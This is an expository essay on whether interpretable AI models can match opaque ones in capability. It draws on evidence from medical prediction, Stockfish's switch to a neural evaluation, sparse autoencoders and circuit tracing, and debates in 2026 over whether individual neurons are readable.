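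A high ratio among simple models does not by itself show that they are accurate. If "good" means close to the best model in the same class, the ratio is 1 when every model in the class is equally bad. For example, a decision tree that tests only one pixel will misclassify most photographs, whichever pixel it tests. Unpredictability is also not enough to make small models competitive. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, yet language models have kept getting better at predicting it as they have grown.

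### Testing the claim on medical records and speech

Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, also favours models that people can read, but is less optimistic than Rudin about their accuracy. He says the most accurate models are usually not very intelligible, and that intelligible models such as logistic regression, small trees and rule lists are usually less accurate.

*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) compares models on medical and sound data. It measures performance by AUC, the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The neural network in the table below is a recurrent one, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. Its figures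 are the best from several network sizes.

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (sepsis patients) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Need for ventilation (sepsis patients) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Death (HIV patients) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Success of therapy (HIV patients) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Recognising stop sounds in speech | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

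The network beat the better of the two simple models by 0.04 to 0.12 on every task. Four of the tasks use the kind of data Rudin has in mind, including blood counts and vital signs, so the results count against the idea that simple models almost always perform about as well.

The comparison gives the network an advantage, though. In the speech task, the logistic regression has 27 parameters (one weight for each of 26 measurements of the sound, plus a constant), so it used only one moment at a time, while the network could also use earlier ones. The logistic regression for sepsis had the same limit. An analyst working as Rudin recommends would add columns for recent history, such as the change in a patient's breathing rate over six hours. The decision trees also came from standard software that builds them step by step, without searching for the best tree overall. Better data preparation and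 a better search might narrow these gaps, but the experiment does not show by how much.

### Shah's reply about simple tasks

Shah accepted that people should use interpretable models where they work, but thought the evidence came from simple tasks with few inputs. He did not expect it to carry over to image classifiers or speech recognition, let alone general AI.

Shah's example was the speech task of Wu and colleagues, the closest in their paper to what neural networks usually do. It involved detecting stop sounds, such as "b" and "g", which briefly block the flow of air. Although this is far easier than transcribing speech, Shah put the decision tree at about 0.75 AUC and the network at about 0.95. A model at 0.75 ranks one in four pairs of cases in the wrong order, and a model at 0.95 one in twenty.

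The tree does better in the paper's results, where a full-sized one has an AUC of 0.87, so Shah's figure probably refers to much smaller trees. But an average prediction from the full-sized tree involves about 59 questions, too many for a person to follow comfortably, so the tree can approach the network's performance here only by becoming more complex.

A hidden Markov model, a different kind of readable model, came closer. It sorts each moment of a recording into one of a limited number of states, which people can inspect one by one. With 75 states it reached 0.93. Nobody could work through its 9,675 parameters by hand, but its individual parts have some meaning. How much accuracy an interpretable model loses on this task therefore depends a good deal on what "interpretable" means.

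Filan had cited the paper in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* as evidence that training could reward transparent structure at little cost. The method of Wu and colleagues, tree regularisation, trains a network to minimise

prediction error + λ × average number of questions in a decision tree that imitates the network

The number of questions does not change smoothly as the network's weights change, so ordinary training cannot reduce it directly. Wu and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate the number from the weights, then trained the main network to reduce that estimate instead.

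On the speech task, moderate pressure towards simplicity produced a network with an AUC of 0.90, and the tree imitating it used about 28 questions. Stronger pressure cut this to about 23, but the AUC fell to 0.75. The tree agreed with its network on only 85% of test cases in the speech task and 81% to 93% in the medical ones. The network still makes the predictions, so the tree is open to Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations.

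Filan agreed with Shah that the method did not work very well. He defended the paper as the first in its line of research and as an illustration of what might work later. He thought OpenAI's study of circuits in an image classifier was better evidence for transparency, though not totally compelling either.

Image recognition supports Shah more clearly. According to AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), decision trees trailed neural networks by up to 40% in accuracy on image datasets. Earlier hybrids of trees and networks had failed to match networks even on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. The article presented this gap as a problem to solve. The gap arises because a single pixel, unlike a patient's age, means almost nothing alone. A few rules can recognise a dog only after the pixels have been turned into features such as ears and fur, and neural networks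 are by far the best tool for that.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She argues that designers can still build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy, and suggests having the model reason from similar cases. It might classify a lump on a mammogram by pointing to an earlier scan in which a lump had the same blurred edge. A doctor can check whether the two lumps look alike. But if a neural network judges the resemblance, that judgement is still opaque.

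The parity argument requires an interpretable system that can write software and do research. These tasks are more like image recognition than like making predictions from a table of arrest records, because nobody has prepared a column for each idea that might matter in a computer program. Rudin's evidence is about decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She could be entirely right about those, and interpretable systems could still be far behind opaque ones at writing software and doing research.

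### Building a car or repairing an elephant

The AI safety researcher David Krueger (2022), in *Cars and Elephants*, argued that if highly capable interpretable systems were possible, it would probably be better to build them than to reverse-engineer opaque ones. He compared the choice to that of someone who wants a safe vehicle and owns a broken car and a healthy elephant. That person could repair the car, or could study the elephant to make it safe and predictable. The car stood for systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic, probability and separate modules, and studying the elephant stood for research on the insides of neural networks.

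Krueger reasoned that people can build competitive interpretable systems only if intelligent behaviour rests on simple principles that they can recognise. Older AI research had already suggested some candidates. He saw no reason why extracting such principles from a trained network should be easier than designing a system around them. If no such principles exist, he added, interpreting trained networks should not be expected to produce safe and competitive systems either. His argument is about where to direct effort if parity is possible, and is not evidence that it is. He also doubted that people could understand existing networks in terms of simple parts.

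John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that researchers did not have an engineered system that only needed repair. Nobody knew the principles needed to build one, he argued, and the purpose of studying neural networks was to learn them. Krueger answered that if researchers had to discover the basic principles of intelligence inside a network, interpreting it would be much harder too. He also doubted that this was the main reason people gave for the work, since they usually said it was meant to detect deception or other bad behaviour.

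Wentworth had a more specific worry, that the labels in a readable program could be misleading. A program might contain a box labelled "patient is in pain" and reason from it in clear steps. But if a neural network fills in the box, it may have learned to do so whenever the patient is on a certain ward, and every later step that relied on the label would be misleading too. Wentworth liked the idea of building readable logic on top of neural networks, but thought that people would first have to interpret the networks to know what the symbols meant. Krueger thought that experiments, or a better theory of training, might provide enough confidence without interpreting the networks.

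Other readers were divided. One pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, already worked, while nobody could say how to build by hand a system that did many of the same things. Today's models can do far more, so a hand-built system now has more to match. The same reader conceded that researchers had not yet extracted from a large network any algorithm that people could not have written more easily themselves.

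Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought a capable network might be made of understandable pieces and still be too intricate for people to assemble. Its behaviour could depend on exactly which pieces form and how they connect, and training might find such an arrangement much more easily than engineers could. If so, people could come to understand a competitive system without being able to build one by hand.

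Krueger replied that the difficulty had to appear somewhere, either in finding the pieces or in putting them together, and that researchers should probably do some of both. In a later post, *Mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering*, he wrote that the main obstacle was people's ability to understand an explanation of something so complex, and he expected this to be no easier to overcome by taking a system apart than by building it. He acknowledged that recognising a circuit might be easier than designing one, but noted that researchers first have to find it in the network.

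## The view that opacity is the price of capability

Nanda's suggestion that training can find arrangements too intricate for engineers to assemble is part of a wider view of why neural networks work. On this view, they are capable because developers let training choose the computation, whether or not anyone can follow it. Requiring the computation to be understandable would rule out some of what training could find, so an interpretable system would trail an opaque one that had the same resources.

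### The bitter lesson

People usually cite the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) for this view. In it, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. Matuschak's summary, *Rich Sutton*, lists his examples as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

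Sutton's explanation is that researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge of the problem one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Methods that can use the extra computation then overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

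Sutton's second lesson bears more directly on interpretability. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. If he is right, a system that has to reason in concepts people can name will have only crude versions of the concepts it needs.

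### How a neural network replaced Stockfish's chess knowledge

The volunteers who develop the free chess engine Stockfish publish their test results, which make it possible to measure the effect of replacing human knowledge with a neural network. To choose a move, Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies, skipping lines that cannot affect the choice, and uses an evaluation to score the positions it reaches. Until 2020, the evaluation was a formula that experts wrote by hand using chess concepts. In an invented example, the formula might add 3 points for an extra knight, subtract 0.5 for an exposed king and add 0.3 for a well-placed rook, for a total of 2.8. A programmer who disagreed with the score could find the term responsible.

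On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network called NNUE as an alternative evaluation. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network calculates a score from basic inputs and learned to do this from the evaluations of millions of positions. After a typical move, the engine has to recalculate only parts of the network. Even so, the new version examined a little over 50 million positions a second, about half as many as the old one, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

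The slower engine was much stronger. In a test of 60,000 fast games it won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which gave it 63% of the points. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a lead of d points should score, on average, a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A share of 63% corresponds to a lead of about 93 points. The lead was 89 points in a second test with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads.

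The formula kept a smaller role for a while. A patch from the same day, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), used the network only in positions where the two sides had roughly equal material, because the formula was faster. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 12 came out on 2 September 2020 with the network switched on by default. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put its lead over the previous release at about 130 Elo points, some of which came from retuning the rest of the engine.

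The developers then stopped improving the formula but kept it in the program because they thought they might find further inputs for the network in its code. That did not happen, and they deleted the formula in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons. They thought the formula was "probably the best of its class", but it took up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and removing it weakened the program by only about 2 Elo points. By then, Stockfish used the formula only for quick, rough scores of positions that were nearly decided. *Stockfish 16.1* (2024), the first release without the formula, used a second network for those positions.

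One estimate puts the formula 93 points behind the network just after developers stopped working on the formula. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* documentation page puts it about 250 points behind, but by then the networks had improved for several years while the formula stayed the same. Stockfish gained about 80 points a year in the five years up to version 14, so the gap grew from a little over a year of progress to about three years. The parity argument's fifth premise describes this process, in which a readable method falls behind, its developers stop working on it, and the gap widens.

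The same history also counts against a strong reading of the view. The developers of Stockfish 11, the last release before the network, estimated that it could hold its own against the human world champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. People had written the terms of its evaluation formula and could inspect them, though nobody could have worked through the millions of positions behind each move. Chess engines had therefore become far stronger than any human without an opaque evaluation, and adopting one gained them the last 93 points.

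Human ideas also kept improving Stockfish after 2020, alongside extra computation. For version 18, contributors gave the network inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and the engine was up to 46 points stronger than version 17. Version 19 dropped the redundant threat inputs, added inputs for pairs of pawns, and was up to 44 points stronger again. The Stockfish team trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, compared with millions in 2020. However, people can know what goes into the network without knowing how the network combines it.

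### Judgement that nobody can write down

In Stockfish, the search remained explicit code while the judgement of positions moved into a network. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, had a similar division. People can check its search, because each line is a sequence of board positions. The network scores how promising each position is. It learned to do this from a huge number of games, and nobody can turn a score into a list of reasons.

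Human experts seem to work in much the same way. A Go professional who had to choose the move he could best justify in words would probably play much worse, because most of his skill lies in a sense of the position that he cannot explain. If pressed for reasons, he may make some up. One sign of this is that he keeps his conclusion even when the reason he gave turns out to be wrong.

This is good evidence that experts cannot describe how their own judgement works, but weaker evidence that no readable account of it exists. A Go professional cannot inspect his own neurons, but researchers can record and change every number inside a network.

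An engineer who wanted a transparent image classifier might build a model that describes which objects can appear in a photograph, their poses, the positions of the light and camera, and how light reaches the lens. Every part of the model would have a meaning, but it would have a great many parameters and run very slowly. Computer vision researchers tried approximations of this approach, and neural networks performed far better. The networks rely partly on shortcuts such as distinctive textures, so they may mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. Any system that classifies images this well may have to be a huge collection of such shortcuts.

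### How tangled a capable system has to be

The computer engineer Wei Dai expected the same of more general systems. Suppose that deep learning, aimed only at capability, produced a human-level AI, and that researchers then rewrote it as code. Dai guessed that the result would be what programmers call spaghetti code, with so many modules and interactions between them that no team of people could understand it.

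The interactions matter more than the modules because there can be far more of them. Among n modules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 modules have 499,500. An engineer who needed an hour to check each pair and worked 2,000 hours a year would take about 250 years to check them all. For 10,000 modules it would take about 25,000 years. But if each module interacted with only five others, 10,000 modules would have 25,000 connections, and a team of thirteen could check them in a year. Dai's guess is therefore mainly that nothing in training keeps the connections few.

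Chris Olah, who then worked on interpretability at OpenAI, was more hopeful. Evan Hubinger described Olah's position in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Olah accepted that the code for a network might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but thought people would be able to understand it. Dai doubted that anyone could translate a network, which computes with continuous quantities, into the discrete steps of ordinary code. Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh replied that the goal was numerical code, which people can also understand, and that the test was whether this code could replace the network without losing accuracy. Researchers studying trained networks have since found some signs that they are simpler than Dai supposed.

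Daniel Filan replied to Dai that intelligence may have a fairly simple mathematical core, even if not every intelligent system is built around it. He pointed to probability theory, the theory of rational choice and AIXI, a definition of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computation. He admitted he might be biased because he had trained in the research group of Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI.

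One critic objected that such theories need far too much computation to run as they stand. The critic argued that the hard part of building an intelligent machine is finding shortcuts that make it practical to run, so most of what there is to understand is in the shortcuts. Filan answered that a shortcut can have a simple mathematical core too. Stockfish's search, for example, is based on alpha-beta, a method that skips most lines of play. Mathematicians can prove that, in its basic form, alpha-beta still finds the same best move as a full search to the same depth.

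Filan expected planning to be easier to understand than recognition, because planning seemed more likely to rely on crisp algorithms. Rohin Shah expected the opposite for systems that surpass people, and gave the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert commentators during the program's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Chess engines fit Filan's view, since their planning stayed readable and their recognition did not. But programmers wrote that planning by hand, so it doesn't show whether a network that learns to plan would use an equally clean algorithm. The evidence from Go did not settle this either. In a review on the same forum as evhub's post, Filan noted that mathematicians have a satisfactory theory of Go's late endgame, but that as far as he knew nobody could say whether the strongest programs used it.

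Filan also thought that the lack of results so far was weak evidence, because few people had tried to make capable networks transparent. His critic suggested that few had tried because doing so does not help much with useful work, but Filan thought researchers had overlooked the idea. Lack of effort is a weaker explanation now than when he wrote this in 2020, because companies have since put teams on the problem, including the OpenAI team that trained the sparse models with readable circuits.

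A tangled system may also be less capable than it could be. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that a detailed look inside language models would reveal "an incredible mess" of hacks and coincidences. It argues that this mess is probably inefficient and error-prone, so untangling it would make the system more capable and easier to direct. If so, some of the opacity of present systems is a defect that reduces their performance. The post still expects the fastest route to more powerful AI to remain one that reveals little about how the systems work. Both claims can be true if untangling a model increases capability more slowly than training a larger one does.

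### What a restriction does to the best model

There is also a mathematical argument that seems to need no evidence. Let F be the set of all models of a certain kind and size, and let G be the readable ones among them. Every model in G is also in F, so

lowest error in F ≤ lowest error in G

No experiment could overturn this. A developer who considers only readable models cannot find a better best model than one who considers them all.

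The inequality does not determine the size of the difference, though, and the difference can be zero. Rudin's Rashomon argument is in effect that it is close to zero on many datasets. The inequality also holds only while G lies inside F. If the readable model is allowed to be larger than the opaque one, as with OpenAI's sparse models, it is no longer in F, and the comparison becomes one of the resources each model needs.

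More importantly, developers never obtain the best model in a set. They obtain whichever one their training finds, using limited data. Its error has three sources:

error = lowest error in the set + error from limited data + error from imperfect training

A large set of models makes the first term smaller but can make the second larger, because it offers more ways to fit noise in the data (overfitting). Restricting the set can reduce overfitting and also make it easier to find a good model. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as such a restriction and explains why it may or may not reduce accuracy.

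In the invented figures below, the best readable model is 3 percentage points worse than the best model overall. The error from limited data is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as is common in statistics, and the error from imperfect training stays the same.

| Training data | All models | Readable models only |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 5 + 6 + 2 = 13% | 8 + 2 + 1 = 11% |
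| 4 times as much | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10% | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10% |
| 100 times as much | 5 + 0.6 + 2 = 7.6% | 8 + 0.2 + 1 = 9.2% |

The restriction goes from helping to hurting as the amount of data grows. This may explain how Rudin and Sutton can both be right about the cases they know. Rudin works with tabular datasets that are often small and noisy, where a restriction prevents much overfitting. Sutton describes what happens as resources grow, when the benefit of a restriction shrinks but its drawback remains. Frontier language models train on enormous amounts of text, so they are much closer to the bottom row. Developers of opaque models can also limit overfitting in other ways, such as penalising large weights, which reduces the restriction's advantage in the top row.

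The result depends on the assumed 3-point gap. If the best readable model were as good as the best model overall, the restriction would do no harm at any scale.

### Costly today or impossible

The view that opacity is the price of capability can mean that interpretable systems are too expensive at present (the compute multiplier k is large), or that no amount of money and computation would make them competitive (k has no finite value). Most of the evidence supports only the first, weaker claim.

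Olah made his best-known remark on the subject in reply to a reader of evhub's post, who worried that interpretability research might speed up AI by teaching developers to design better models. Olah thought this unlikely to happen soon. He said that "principled model design" was much less effective than ordinary machine learning combined with automated searches for better network designs, and would need a lot of progress before it could seriously compete. The best example he could offer of understanding that had improved a model was a study of the checkerboard patterns that networks left in the images they generated. Even there, the gain was mostly in getting models to do what their designers intended, and less in scores on a standard benchmark.

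Shah questioned how far ordinary machine learning succeeds without understanding. He argued that putting parts together at random mostly fails in AI, as it does in engineering, and that people overlook this because they do not see the failed attempts. On the other side, Hubinger noted that evolution produced general intelligence by blind search, which is strong evidence that a process can create intelligence without understanding it. This leaves open whether a process that involves understanding could also succeed, and Hubinger thought such a route might be longer or shorter than one without it.

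Direct attempts to build interpretable systems that rival opaque ones are still small. *Constructability*, a proposal for AI systems in plain code, describes an image classifier made up of small networks. According to a reader's comment quoting the result, the classifier reached 79% accuracy on a task where guessing would give 50%, while ordinary deep learning reached 92%, so the classifier made more than two and a half times as many errors. A gap of that size in an early attempt is weak evidence about whether more work would close it. The reader suggested that the team try text instead of images.

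Sutton's history is strong evidence against systems that people design by hand, but much weaker evidence against readable systems that a computer finds. CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three-rule list, searches an enormous number of possible lists, and Filan hoped to make training itself favour readable networks. Both are general methods that can use more computation, as Sutton recommends. They would still fail if no readable model were good enough, or if readable models became too hard to find as tasks grew more complex. Proving that parity is impossible would require showing that one of these things happens however much computation the search receives. Chess does not show this, and the disadvantages measured so far in language models come from systems much smaller than frontier models.

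## The view that opaque models can be read after training

The comparisons so far have treated the interpretable system and the opaque one as two different systems. If researchers could read an opaque model after training, the frontier model would itself become interpretable, and no separate interpretable system would have to compete with it. Training would need no extra compute, so the multiplier k would be 1, and all the extra work of interpretability would be in reading the model.

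If researchers needed a year after training to understand each new model, the best model they understood would always be a year old. When frontier compute grows fivefold a year, that is the same delay as k = 5. The view therefore depends on trained networks having a structure that people can follow, and on people finding it quickly.

### Olah's curve

In 2019, Hubinger described Chris Olah's early view of how readability might change as models improve. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they are too weak to learn proper concepts and rely on confused mixtures instead. Even stronger models learn crisp concepts, much like the ones people use, and become easier to read again. Models that surpass human ability may use concepts that people do not have, which would make them harder to read.

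For example, a weak image classifier might recognise dogs by a brown patch above a green one, while a better one might have a part that detects ears. A classifier far better than any person might rely on a pattern that nobody has noticed.

If the curve is right, making a model more capable can also make it easier to read, up to a point. The curve was a guess based largely on image classifiers, and nobody knew where the most capable language models would fall on it.

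### Finding features, tracing a circuit and testing it

Much of the post-hoc work on language models starts with a sparse autoencoder. At a chosen layer, the model holds a list of numbers x for each token. The autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of fixed directions d, one for each feature, multiplied by how active each feature is:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant and no f can be negative. In the basic version, training adjusts the directions to minimise

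(reconstruction error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term penalises activity, so most features are zero for any given token. Researchers can check whether they have named a feature correctly by changing how active it is. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in its answers even when the bridge was irrelevant.

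Naming a feature does not explain how the model uses it. To find out, researchers take a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature adds to the features in later layers, which is roughly its activity times the strength of the connection. They keep the largest contributions and trace them back from the output to the words of the prompt, which gives them a proposed circuit.

In Anthropic's best-known result of this kind, from March 2025, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude answered with a line ending in "starving rabbit". TIME reports that at the break between the lines, Claude was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers had expected it to choose one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

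The trace alone does not prove that Claude used this plan, since a feature can be active without affecting the result. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen describes the usual test, in which researchers turn off part of the model and see whether it stops doing what that part is supposed to do. When the team suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude ended its line with "habit". When they added "green", Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme, which shows that the planned word shaped the sentence leading up to it.

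Even on short prompts, this method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, and people needed a few hours to understand each trace. Each trace also covers only one prompt, so it falls well short of a mechanistic understanding of the model.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance it explains:

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

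Perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and always guessing the average list of activations scores 0%. Sparse autoencoders often score 90% or more. But *stefanhex s shortform* reports scores of 72% to 87% for a much cruder method, which sorts the lists into clusters and replaces each list with a typical one from its cluster. A version that first extracted the main directions of variation did about as well as basic sparse autoencoders. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

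The usual scores can be similar for a sparse autoencoder fitted to a trained transformer and one fitted to a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. One possible reason is that patterns in the text itself remain after it passes through the random weights.

The model's performance also depends on activity that the autoencoder leaves out. In 2024, OpenAI replaced the activity at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. In effect, this partly readable version had k = 10, a lag of 1.4 years when compute grows fivefold a year. Replacing the activity at every layer would probably reduce performance further. Researchers normally avoid this loss by leaving the original model unchanged and using the reconstruction only for study, but the model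 then still uses the activity that nobody has explained.

Some of that part may be concepts too rare for an autoencoder to pick up. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

A list of features may also miss how concepts relate to one another. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, discussed this in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. A model can arrange the days of the week in a circle, with each day a seventh of a turn from the next. Seven separate features would identify each day but leave out the rule that connects them.

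Progress on superposition would not be enough either. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, lists five more obstacles before the "final challenge" of understanding the network itself.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Sparse autoencoders are needed only if neurons are unreadable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata published on 15 October 2026, argues that most neurons are readable. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 research that convinced many people of the opposite. He calls the new essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis.

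His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The neuron fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as evidence that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. When Cammarata looked at the images again, he noticed that a cat's face and the front of a car share a V shape.

This explanation also fits images outside the original puzzle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by different kinds of object. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge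 Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape links them.

### How neurons branch out

Cammarata thinks that a neuron usually gains meanings by branching out from one it already has, which he calls recursive generalization. If superposition were the cause instead, the combination of meanings would be arbitrary, and knowing one would give no clue to the others. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last of these would think they had nothing in common.

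Another neuron fired on "pr", on some coded web addresses and on some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words too.

He blames the bad reputation of InceptionV1's neurons on weak tools and on the network's design, which overloaded its later layers. When he first studied the network, he found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With later improvements in design, and no change in size or training data, he judges 99% to 100% of them to be easily interpretable. Developers had made these improvements to help deep layers learn, without considering readability. If his judgement is sound, learning and readability improved together here, as on the middle part of Olah's curve, which counts against the idea that capability always requires opacity.

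### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The essay's most quoted figures concern the "poles" of neurons in a language model. In InceptionV1, a neuron's output is never negative. In many newer language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the result a can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds

a × w

to the token's list, where w is a set of numbers fixed by training. If a is 3, the neuron adds 3w. If a is −2, it subtracts 2w, which pushes the list in the opposite direction. Each sign is a pole, and the two can have different meanings.

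In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so roughly 65,000 to 130,000 of its poles would not yet be understood.

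Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes a network look easier to interpret than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that has one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative is counted as two poles with one function each.

Several reports compare the 90% with Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, in which only about 2% of neurons were judged readable. That project used a much older model, GPT-2 XL, and a different test. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and the researchers measured how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

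A neuron with a single function could have failed that test because GPT-4 described it badly. It could also meet the new standard while much of its activity remained hard to predict. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks the essay is important but overstated, warns that the two percentages are not directly comparable.

A better comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata returned to it with modern AI tools and, according to Hindustan Times, found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the rise from 1.7%. Better tools and a more lenient standard must each account for part of the rise, but the figures do not show how much.

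### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he found the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thought several of its examples still looked like neurons with several meanings.

According to the essay, a neuron with two or three meanings is best seen as having a few meanings grouped together because the network treats them as similar. To that extent, the dispute is about a definition. But researchers can test whether a description lets someone predict when the neuron will fire.

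Such tests are necessary because people are good at finding a common thread after the fact. Hyperdimensional invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and then reveals that Italy manufactures all of them. The example is meant to show that a strange list can have a simple explanation. But suppose that any one description has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting an arbitrary list. An analyst with 3,000 descriptions to choose from would find at least one that fits with a probability of

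1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

Cammarata's V shape is more convincing than this because it also fits flames and pool tables.

Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even if every neuron had a single function. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and far more combinations of three or more.

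Cammarata expects the task to get easier as it proceeds. He compares it to a crossword, in which every answer limits the ones around it, and thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking a vague concept such as deception out of a mass of unlabelled neurons. He also suggests that studying neurons in this way might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls this highly speculative. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay as a whole amounted to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

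### The technical paper and two later tests

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and fire predictably. Its tests of a description include whether it helps to detect when a neuron fires, simulate its activity and write new inputs that activate it. The paper also compares neurons with random directions in the model's activity, which helps to catch explanations that would fit anything. One neuron responds to "Colorado" and, rarely, to "tornado", which has the same ending.

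To measure sparsity, the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer for each token, set the rest to zero and checked how much worse the model's predictions became. Their model sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. It also has one expert that handles every token, which the researchers left untouched. Keeping the most active 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the loss by 2.9%. By the relationship Filan used, in which loss falls with training compute C as C^−0.05, this is like cutting training compute by a factor of 1.029^20 ≈ 1.8.

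This loss is smaller than the one GPT-4's autoencoder caused, but the result shows only how many neurons someone would have to explain. A model with 40 such layers would still use 12,800 neurons for every token.

The sparsity figures also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token, because it had about 35 times as many neurons in total. A larger model may therefore need a much longer explanation for each token it writes, even if its individual neurons are easier to read.

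A separate study supports Cammarata on what single neurons do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model from Meta fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Both answers contain "John" (the program is John the Ripper), and the neuron pushes the model towards that word. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

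In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they switched neurons off to test their explanations, they usually had to change many before the model got a fact wrong, though most of the neurons involved represented something related to that fact. Someone examining the model can therefore recognise neurons related to a fact, but would have to find many of them to be sure of removing it.

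### Complete understanding or useful tools

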